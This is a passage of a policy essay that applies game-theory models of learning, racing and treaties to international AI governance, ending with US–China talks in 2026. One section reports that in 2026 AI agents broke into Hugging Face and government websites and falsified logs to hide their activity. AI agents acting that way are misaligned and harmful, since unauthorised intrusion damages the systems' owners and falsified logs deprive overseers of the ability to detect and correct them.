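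| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If both teams know each other's capabilities and their own, a narrow lead is dangerous. When the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were any more careful, its rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

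If teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks, because they assume they are behind. A weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, and this becomes unlikely as μ rises. If teams know nothing, each chooses the same moderate or high level of safety, because no team has particular reason to think cutting corners will decide the race.

Knowing nothing is always the safest of the three cases. With five teams, a μ of 2 and maximum enmity, for example, the chance of disaster is 60 percent if the teams know nothing and 67 percent if they know everything. This resembles Na and Shin's result that countries cooperate better before they know their own stakes, although Armstrong and colleagues' model has no treaty. Moving from knowing one's own capability to knowing everyone's raises the danger at maximum enmity but lowers it in the last row of the table. Adding teams increases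 the danger in most cases.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the chance that the first one wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. If one state leads by 0.1, it wins 65 percent of the time when m is 6 and 73 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues'.

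Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is very decisive. In their main simulation, this happens when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. At lower values, luck affects the result so much that a state that knows its rival is close behind has little to gain from skimping on safety. Such a state quickly becomes more careful as m falls, while states that don't know their rival's capability adjust more slowly. Even in very decisive races, the difference between public and private knowledge may be small. For the values in that simulation, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49 percent chance of disaster under both when the higher score always wins.

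A race in which states know nothing about their capabilities is at least as safe as one in which each privately knows its own, however much luck matters, but states are unlikely to stay that ignorant for long. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly say that AI researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was, and so were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how such ignorance ended for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily and worried less about safety. By this reasoning, a race becomes more dangerous as the route to the goal becomes clearer, even if nobody learns anything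 new about the danger.

Other historical cases from Emery-Xu and colleagues show how misjudging a rival can speed up a race. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. American officials believed they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories. The launch of Sputnik, which they class as public information in a close race, also made the United States speed up.

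In both models, states know how dangerous it is to cut corners and are unsure only about one another's capabilities. The results therefore don't show whether states would benefit from learning how dangerous AI is.

### If pushing ahead harms the state that does it

Kolstad and Ulph's upper limit of 1 on γ is harder to justify for AI than for pollution, since a large enough catastrophe could outweigh any benefit to the state that caused it. If γ might be above 1, learning can have the opposite effect.

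Suppose five states could build dangerous AI, and γ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.2. Without learning, they act on the average, 0.75. Two states sign the agreement, the other three build the AI, and the expected total payoff is 3 × (1 − 3.75) = −8.25. Most of this loss comes from the case where γ is 1.2, in which the three outsiders do themselves more harm than good and would not have built the AI if they had known γ.

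If the states learn γ before joining, four sign the treaty when γ is 0.3, and the total is −0.5. When γ is 1.2, all five hold back without a treaty and the total is 0, so the average is −0.25. Even with no treaty in either case, informed states would average −1.25, far better than uninformed states with a treaty.

The higher value makes all the difference. The following table keeps the lower value at 0.3 and changes the higher one.

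| Higher value of γ | No learning | Partial learning | Complete learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2.5 | −4.25 | −3.25 |
| 0.9 | −6 | −2 or −6.5 | −5.5 |
| 1.2 | −8.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first row, no learning is best and partial learning is worst, which is the ranking Kolstad and Ulph usually found. In the second, complete learning does slightly better than none, and partial learning can be best or worst, depending on whether four states sign or two. In the last row, either kind of learning removes nearly all the loss. States that sign first and learn later do as well as states that learn first, because the treaty matters only if γ is 0.3, and four states will sign it for that case.

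Worse news shrinks the coalition until the value passes 1, when restraint is in each state's own interest and no longer depends on a coalition. News about AI would therefore help if it were bad enough to push the value above 1.

Good news could do harm if states were already frightened. If γ had an 80 percent chance of being 1.2, its average would be 1.02, and all five states would hold back if they didn't know the true value. If they learned it, one of them would feel safe enough to push ahead in the mild case, and the expected total would fall from 0 to −0.1. In this example, learning helps as long as the probability of the higher value is below about 78 percent.

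### Holding back only if the rival does

In Kolstad and Ulph's model, a state gains the same amount from pushing ahead whatever the others do. In a race, a state that stops alone loses that gain and also falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) separated these two losses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model of two companies that they think may also apply to the United States and China.

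Each company chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Pacing means keeping level with safety research, and racing means going at full speed.

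Two companies that slow down together each give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps taking profit from it. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is one half, and the risk is constant whenever a company is ahead of safety. The two costs are then 0.5 and 1, and the outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with them:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
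- Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and the companies do better if they pace.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, and it no longer pays to race against a rival that always races.

The upper limit corresponds to a γ of 1. Between the limits, bad news gives the companies a reason to slow down together but not alone, so each will slow down only if it believes the other will too. Some leaders of AI companies describe their position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

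Information about rivals also helps to keep companies at a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because each company can respond to what it sees and fears the other's response. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use knowledge of their rivals' capabilities only to decide when to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company may see its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases a product, and a company that breaks the safe pace can build up a lead in the meantime. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, companies can keep to the safe pace despite a delay about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

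*Racing to Ruin* adds uncertainty about whether a company's rival is rational or of a type that never stops. A company can stop for good. In the version where two rational companies would always prefer to stop together, disaster is certain if they trust each other too little. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. Detecting more quickly that the other has stopped can then make things worse before it makes them better, because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

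Roussel and colleagues studied the same choice for two states deciding whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly all work. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. In their model, a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a pausing state that wins never does. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of winning safely. If the loser gets nothing, a state pauses under their formulas only if C is at least as high as shown here.

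| | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| State that is clearly behind, little luck | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| State that is clearly ahead, little luck | any cost | 1.4 |

The state that is behind is the hardest to persuade, because racing gives it a chance to catch up. Equal states are more willing to pause when luck plays a larger part in the race, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues describe this luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the states always wins in their formula, so the luck can only represent uncertainty about which state wins. They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, and cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but it doesn't show that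 any government puts C above the values in the table.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* supports part of this argument with a simple model of two blocs. The 2025 paper concludes that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that abandons it then loses more security. An agreement is also more stable if suddenly breaking it gives a state only a small advantage in the race.

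*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gains a large advantage, states will race as though there were no risk of catastrophe, however severe the catastrophe would be. This can happen when a state's restraint does nothing to reduce the risk. If a state expects its rival to deploy a system anyway, and disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first, then the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not the state races, so its choice depends only on the prize.

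The same problem can arise among the five states. Suppose that if any state pushes ahead, there is a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100, and that the chance is no greater if all five push ahead. If the other four hold back, a state that pushes ahead gains 10 and expects to lose 12, so it holds back too. If even one other state is pushing ahead, it gains 10 and adds nothing to the danger, so it joins in. Even very bad news about the risk can therefore lead to a race. A treaty would help by assuring each state that all the others will hold back. Whether alarming evidence will restrain a government thus depends on what the government thinks its own restraint would achieve, as well as how much it fears AI.

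### Governments that believe different things

In Kolstad and Ulph's model, states agree on the probability that γ is high, but governments may not agree on how likely AI risks are. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that scientists, intelligence analysts and political leaders can read the same uncertainty differently even within one government, and that one side's precautions may look like aggression to the other. Roussel and colleagues leave the study of differing beliefs to future research.

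A small example suggests how much differences in belief could matter. Suppose two of the five governments are sure that γ is 1.2 and the other three are sure it is 0.3. The first two hold back whatever the others do. The three sceptics, as they see it, would together suffer only 0.9 from each unit of the dangerous activity, less than the gain of 1, so they push ahead. None of them gains by joining the two worried governments, which have nothing to bargain with because everyone knows they will hold back anyway. Only two states therefore show restraint, whereas four would have signed a treaty if all five had believed that γ was 0.3.

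Side payments could change this. A sceptical government loses 0.7 by holding back, since it gives up 1 and avoids 0.3 of harm. Paying all three sceptics would cost 2.1. Each worried government expects the sceptics' restraint to save it 3.6, so either could pay the whole amount alone and still expect to gain. Differing beliefs can make a deal possible, as differing stakes did in Finus and Pintassilgo's model. But differing beliefs also give a worried government a reason to pretend to be sceptical, much as Helm's governments used scientific doubt as cover.

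The payment could be knowledge. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but if technological leadership is very valuable, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

### Evidence that comes from building

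In Kolstad and Ulph's model, every state learns the true value of γ at the same time and at no cost. Some evidence about AI comes from experiments on existing systems, but some may come only from building the more powerful systems that worry people. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states use a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

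Suppose the five states can find out whether γ is 0.3 or 1.2 only if one of them first builds a dangerous system. This test gives that state a benefit of 1 and does an expected 3.75 of harm across the group, a net loss of 2.75. If the states then decide whether to sign and whether to push ahead, the information raises their expected total payoff by 8, so the test seems worthwhile. But states that could cooperate fully would hold back at either value of γ and wouldn't need the test. The calculation also assumes the states survive the test. If it could cause an irreversible catastrophe, there might be no later decision for the information to improve.

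The state that builds the system also sees the evidence first, and others have reason to doubt what it tells them. Every state benefits when its rivals hold back, whether γ is 0.3 or 1.2, so a state that finds the danger is mild would still like the others to believe it is severe. It could try to prove its sincerity by stopping its own work. If γ is really 0.3, it loses 0.7 by stopping. With one rival, it would gain only 0.3 from the deception, so lying would leave it worse off and the rival could believe the warning. With four rivals that would otherwise all push ahead, it would gain 1.2, which is more than it loses by stopping. A warning is therefore more credible if rivals can check the evidence themselves, for example by repeating the experiment on their own systems.

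## When to negotiate over AI: before or after the evidence arrives

Some advocates of early agreement on AI want companies or states to promise to share the benefits before anyone knows who will receive them, which makes use of distributional uncertainty. Others want to limit dangerous development before anyone knows how dangerous it is, so they have to cope with shared uncertainty. The veil of uncertainty supports early promises to share benefits. It is much less relevant to when to limit development, since a disaster would threaten every state.

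### Promising to share the prize

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the veil of ignorance to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from it. But few people see the need for a joint project so early. Bostrom suggested promoting, in the meantime, the principle that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

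*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that companies sign a similar promise, to donate a large share of any profits so great that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The clause should be in force before any company has a serious prospect of such profits. Signing is cheap at that stage, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, because each company thinks a windfall unlikely. If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion windfall, promising to donate half of it costs $500 million on average. If the company waited until its chance was one in two, the same promise would cost $250 billion.

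The 2021 paper adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Companies that have promised to donate part of the prize compete for a smaller amount, so they have less reason to cut corners. In a simplified version, two companies each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster. The winner must donate half its prize, and both companies value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar of their own. Winning safely is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.3 instead of 0. The leader can be 1.6 times as careful as before without tempting its rival to overtake it.

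| Size of the lead | Leader's safety, without and with the clause | Leader's payoff, without and with | Rival's payoff, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30, 0.48 | 0.30, 0.38 | 0, 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.70, 1 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0, 0.30 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.80 | 0, 0.30 |

A company that knows it is slightly ahead would still sign, because the extra safety is worth more to it than the donation costs. A company that is ahead by more than 0.8 would refuse, because it can be safe or nearly safe without the clause. But it would have signed before it knew who would be ahead, because two companies that each have an even chance of ending up ahead by 1 expect 0.55 with the clause and 0.50 without it. On these assumptions, agreement on the clause depends on the veil of ignorance only if one company might pull far ahead.

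### A bargain between two powers

States could make a similar promise to each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take nearly everything, and will end up with 10,000 units while the other has 1. Both countries have a risk aversion, ρ, of 1, so they care about how many times richer or poorer they become. A country with an even chance of winning therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because winning would give it 100 times that amount and losing would give it one hundredth. If the two agreed beforehand to split the resources equally, each would be sure of 5,000.

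Like Hirshleifer's farmers, the two countries can insure each other only before they know the outcome. Forethought therefore argues that both should prefer an early deal to a later one.

Both countries can prefer an equal split even when the odds are uneven. A country with probability p of winning values its prospects at 10,000^p units, which is less than 5,000 until p reaches about 0.92. Above that, it would demand more than half. At 99 percent, it would want at least 9,120 units, while its rival would accept just over 1.

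The assumption that losing means ruin is why a country with better-than-even odds of winning would still accept an even split. The next table shows the highest chance of winning at which it would do so, for different degrees of risk aversion.

| | Loser keeps 1 unit | Loser keeps 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 70% | 57% |
| ρ = 1 | 92% | 70% |
| ρ = 2 | 99.99% | 89% |

Forethought also assumes that the two countries agree on the odds. If each is 95 percent sure that it will win, each demands at least 6,310 units, and no division can satisfy both.

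The bargain is harder to keep than to make, because the winner would have 5,000 units if it honored the bargain and 10,000 if it broke it. Forethought acknowledges that sanctions or a bad reputation would hardly deter a country with a decisive advantage. It suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that each could respond to small breaches before any breach became decisive. This works only if each can see how strong the other is. A deal with an expiry date would commit them to less, but both might race to be the stronger party when they renegotiated.

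Forethought's more ambitious suggestions include AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the country that built them, and a jointly built force with the same task. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture would work. But the countries have to sign before they know who will win, and the AI meant to enforce the deal may be untested until about the time they find out. Companies also have a problem with enforcement, as Forethought doubts that courts would uphold a private promise of income that depends on contracts nobody has yet made.

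### Limits on development

Other proposals would restrict AI development itself. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, partly modelled on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. The cap would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the technical and legal mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent training runs above a critical level.

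These proposals rest on the fear that a race will make everyone careless, so they don't require governments to be ignorant of who will lead. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that racing developers may refuse the delays needed to test and install methods of control. They argue that finding ways to prevent such coordination failures becomes more important if technology makes them more likely. That is a reason to build institutions early, even if nobody yet knows how strict the rules should be.

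In Kolstad and Ulph's terms, a fixed cap resembles no learning, provided that states can bind themselves to it.

### Does anyone still not know who will lead?

American officials don't talk as if they were behind a veil of ignorance. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States was "obviously" ahead and had to stay ahead. President Donald Trump said that China was second and suggested that nobody else was close. "But whoever wins SI wins," he added. SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's new name for AI in general.

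Politicians have reasons to exaggerate a lead, as Soviet leaders did with their missiles in the 1950s. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports a more cautious view from Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who said that the United States had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

The American lead seems clearer in the chips needed to train and run AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under an American licence. The same article reports that Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". He was defending restrictions on chip sales, so his estimate is not neutral. But the restrictions show that the United States can withhold computing power from China, at least for now.

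On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

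Unlike Hirshleifer's farmers, who could not change the weather, a government can change its odds of leading in AI, so it may prefer to improve those odds instead of insuring itself against losing. Trump's remark that the winner of the race "wins" matches Forethought's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing. That assumption should make a cautious leader more willing to share, yet Trump and Bessent conclude that the United States has to win.

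A visible lead doesn't rule out a bargain, however. On Forethought's numbers, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning values its prospects at 1,585 units and should still accept half of the total. To refuse an even split, the United States would have to be very confident or not much afraid of losing. Its behaviour suggests that it is, or that it doesn't trust China to keep a deal.

The veil has already lifted for nearly every other country. These countries know they will not lead, so they can't offer an equal chance of winning in exchange for a share of the prize. They would need something else that the leaders want. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that offer such countries access to AI technology in return for joining, and others that would close members' markets to states without a safety certificate. These inducements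 work like side payments and don't depend on the recipients being ignorant of their own position.

### The case for waiting

Governments that disagree about the danger may need to see evidence before they accept limits, as they did with cholera. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty soon, but they concede that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm. They therefore propose that governments let citizens report such incidents and require companies to do so.

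Shared evidence would help the five states in the earlier example, where three governments push ahead because they are sure that γ is 0.3 and two hold back because they are sure it is 1.2. If γ is really 0.3, the group loses 1.5 in each period of disagreement, compared with 0.5 once all five accept the truth and four sign a treaty. If γ is really 1.2, the group loses 15 in each period of disagreement and nothing once all five accept the truth. The evidence therefore helps more if γ is 1.2, but each period spent waiting for it also does more damage.

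Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, expects governments to wait too long to limit military AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he predicts that AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic error "forces everyone to reconsider". He wants researchers to work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war. Convincing scenarios might give governments some of the evidence they need without a disaster.

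### What followed the incidents of 2026

Several incidents between July and September 2026 gave governments public evidence about AI systems acting outside human control. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, says that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* says that OpenAI's agents also got into several American government websites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed.

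This comes closer to learning in Kolstad and Ulph's model than most evidence about AI does. The news was public and concerned a danger that could affect any country, but it didn't reveal the value of γ. When an agent breaks into a website, we learn that its developer failed to control it, but we don't learn how likely a much worse failure is.

The United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI at the end of September, after weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of it. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November. The two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House statement of 25 September used the term "Super Intelligence" for the subject of the dialogue, while the Chinese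 statement used "AI".

TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had already agreed to start a dialogue on AI at their summit in Beijing in May. The incidents may therefore not be the reason the two governments came together. AI was also only one subject of talks that covered tariffs and chips, and both leaders had other reasons to show progress.

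The incidents may have affected the content of the talks. In May, Bessent said the main purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". By late September, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he was also mentioning AI agents that nobody can control. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the new channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website, as had happened over the summer. Yet analysts had named autonomous weapons and cyberattacks as common concerns before the May summit, so the governments might have discussed these subjects anyway.

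In November, Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing it.

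The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar notes that neither government explained how anyone would check compliance. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

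By late November, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep people in charge of major military action. None of this limited how powerful a system either country could build. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The same news led people to opposite conclusions. Bessent told an interviewer that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He was wrong about Hugging Face, where the agents ran on an American company's models. But a government that believes this claim will think it has more to gain by pushing ahead, which lowers its estimate of γ. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, instead called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.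 Incidents therefore can't bring governments closer to an agreement unless those governments agree on who or what was to blame.

### Joining now and acting on later findings

States could avoid choosing between early and late agreement by joining now and accepting duties that begin only when an agreed test reveals danger. In the models, this is partial learning, which can produce the best or the worst result, depending on how many states sign.

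The new incident channel is a modest version, because it only requires each government to tell the other. Even so, Triolo points out that both countries first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to their own government, and a common threshold for passing those reports on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel that opens only after such harm can help contain a crisis, but it can't prevent the first one.

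Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that is meant to act earlier. It has three steps:

- Any model whose training uses more than a set amount of compute comes under the treaty.
- AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test AI, audit the model at intervals during its development.
- If the institutes conclude that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states must make sure that its development stops.

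Compute works well as a first filter because it depends on chips from a few suppliers, and governments can track those chips through sales records, customs data and inspections. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The threshold also has to fall over time because, as methods improve, developers need less compute to build an equally capable model. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have governments review it at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the institutes, which would make it harder for a leading state to block them.

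Choosing the judge is more difficult. The most revealing tests need access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for its own country's models. Other members would then have to accept its verdict. A government whose company was about to overtake its rivals would bear most of the loss from a pause, and its own institute would decide whether the pause was necessary. In early 2025 China had no official institute of this kind, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Each side's experts could repeat the other's tests, but each government might fear that the other's experts would steal secrets.

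The institutes would also need to know what counts as an unacceptable risk. The treaty could require developers to show that the risk is below a stated figure. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. AI testing is nowhere near that precise, and Britain's institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

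Researchers disagree about whether to require evidence that a model is dangerous or evidence that it is safe. Luca Righetti argues that a model that can't do the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but a model that can do them isn't necessarily dangerous. He therefore wants tests demanding enough to convince policy-makers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence of safety. Their approach would miss fewer real dangers than Righetti's but cause more unnecessary pauses.

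Suppose only the United States and China can build dangerous systems, and γ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. Each gets 0 if both pause. If both push ahead, each gets 0.4 when γ is 0.3 and −0.6 when it is 0.8, so a pause is worthwhile only at 0.8. If a perfect test reveals γ and they pause only when it is 0.8, each expects 0.2, compared with 0 if they always pause and −0.1 if they have no treaty.

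We can compare two imperfect tests. The first requires proof of danger, and it misses half of the real dangers but never raises a false alarm. The second requires proof of safety, so it misses only a tenth of the dangers but raises a false alarm half of the time when γ is low.

| Expected payoff of each state | High value of γ is 0.8 | High value of γ is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that requires proof of danger | 0.05 | −0.025 |
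| Treaty that requires proof of safety | 0.07 | 0.055 |
| Permanent pause | 0 | 0 |
| No treaty | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The two tests are almost equally good when the high value of γ is 0.8. When it is 0.95, demanding proof of danger gives a worse result than never pushing ahead. The more severe the possible harm, the stronger the case for making developers prove that their systems are safe. The error rates are invented, and nobody knows what they would be for real tests.

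In this example, each state would keep the treaty after a test revealed danger, because if it left, the other would push ahead too. This requires each state to notice quickly when the other resumes development. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would have to include both the United States and China to be effective.

The duty to pause might still deter a country that expects to lead. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, development stops only on the model that failed its audit, and the leader's model is likely to reach a dangerous level first. Its rivals could continue until their own models failed the same audit, so the leader would lose much of its lead. A country that didn't know whether it would be ahead or behind might accept this rule, but one that was sure of leading would probably want every developer to stop at the same time.
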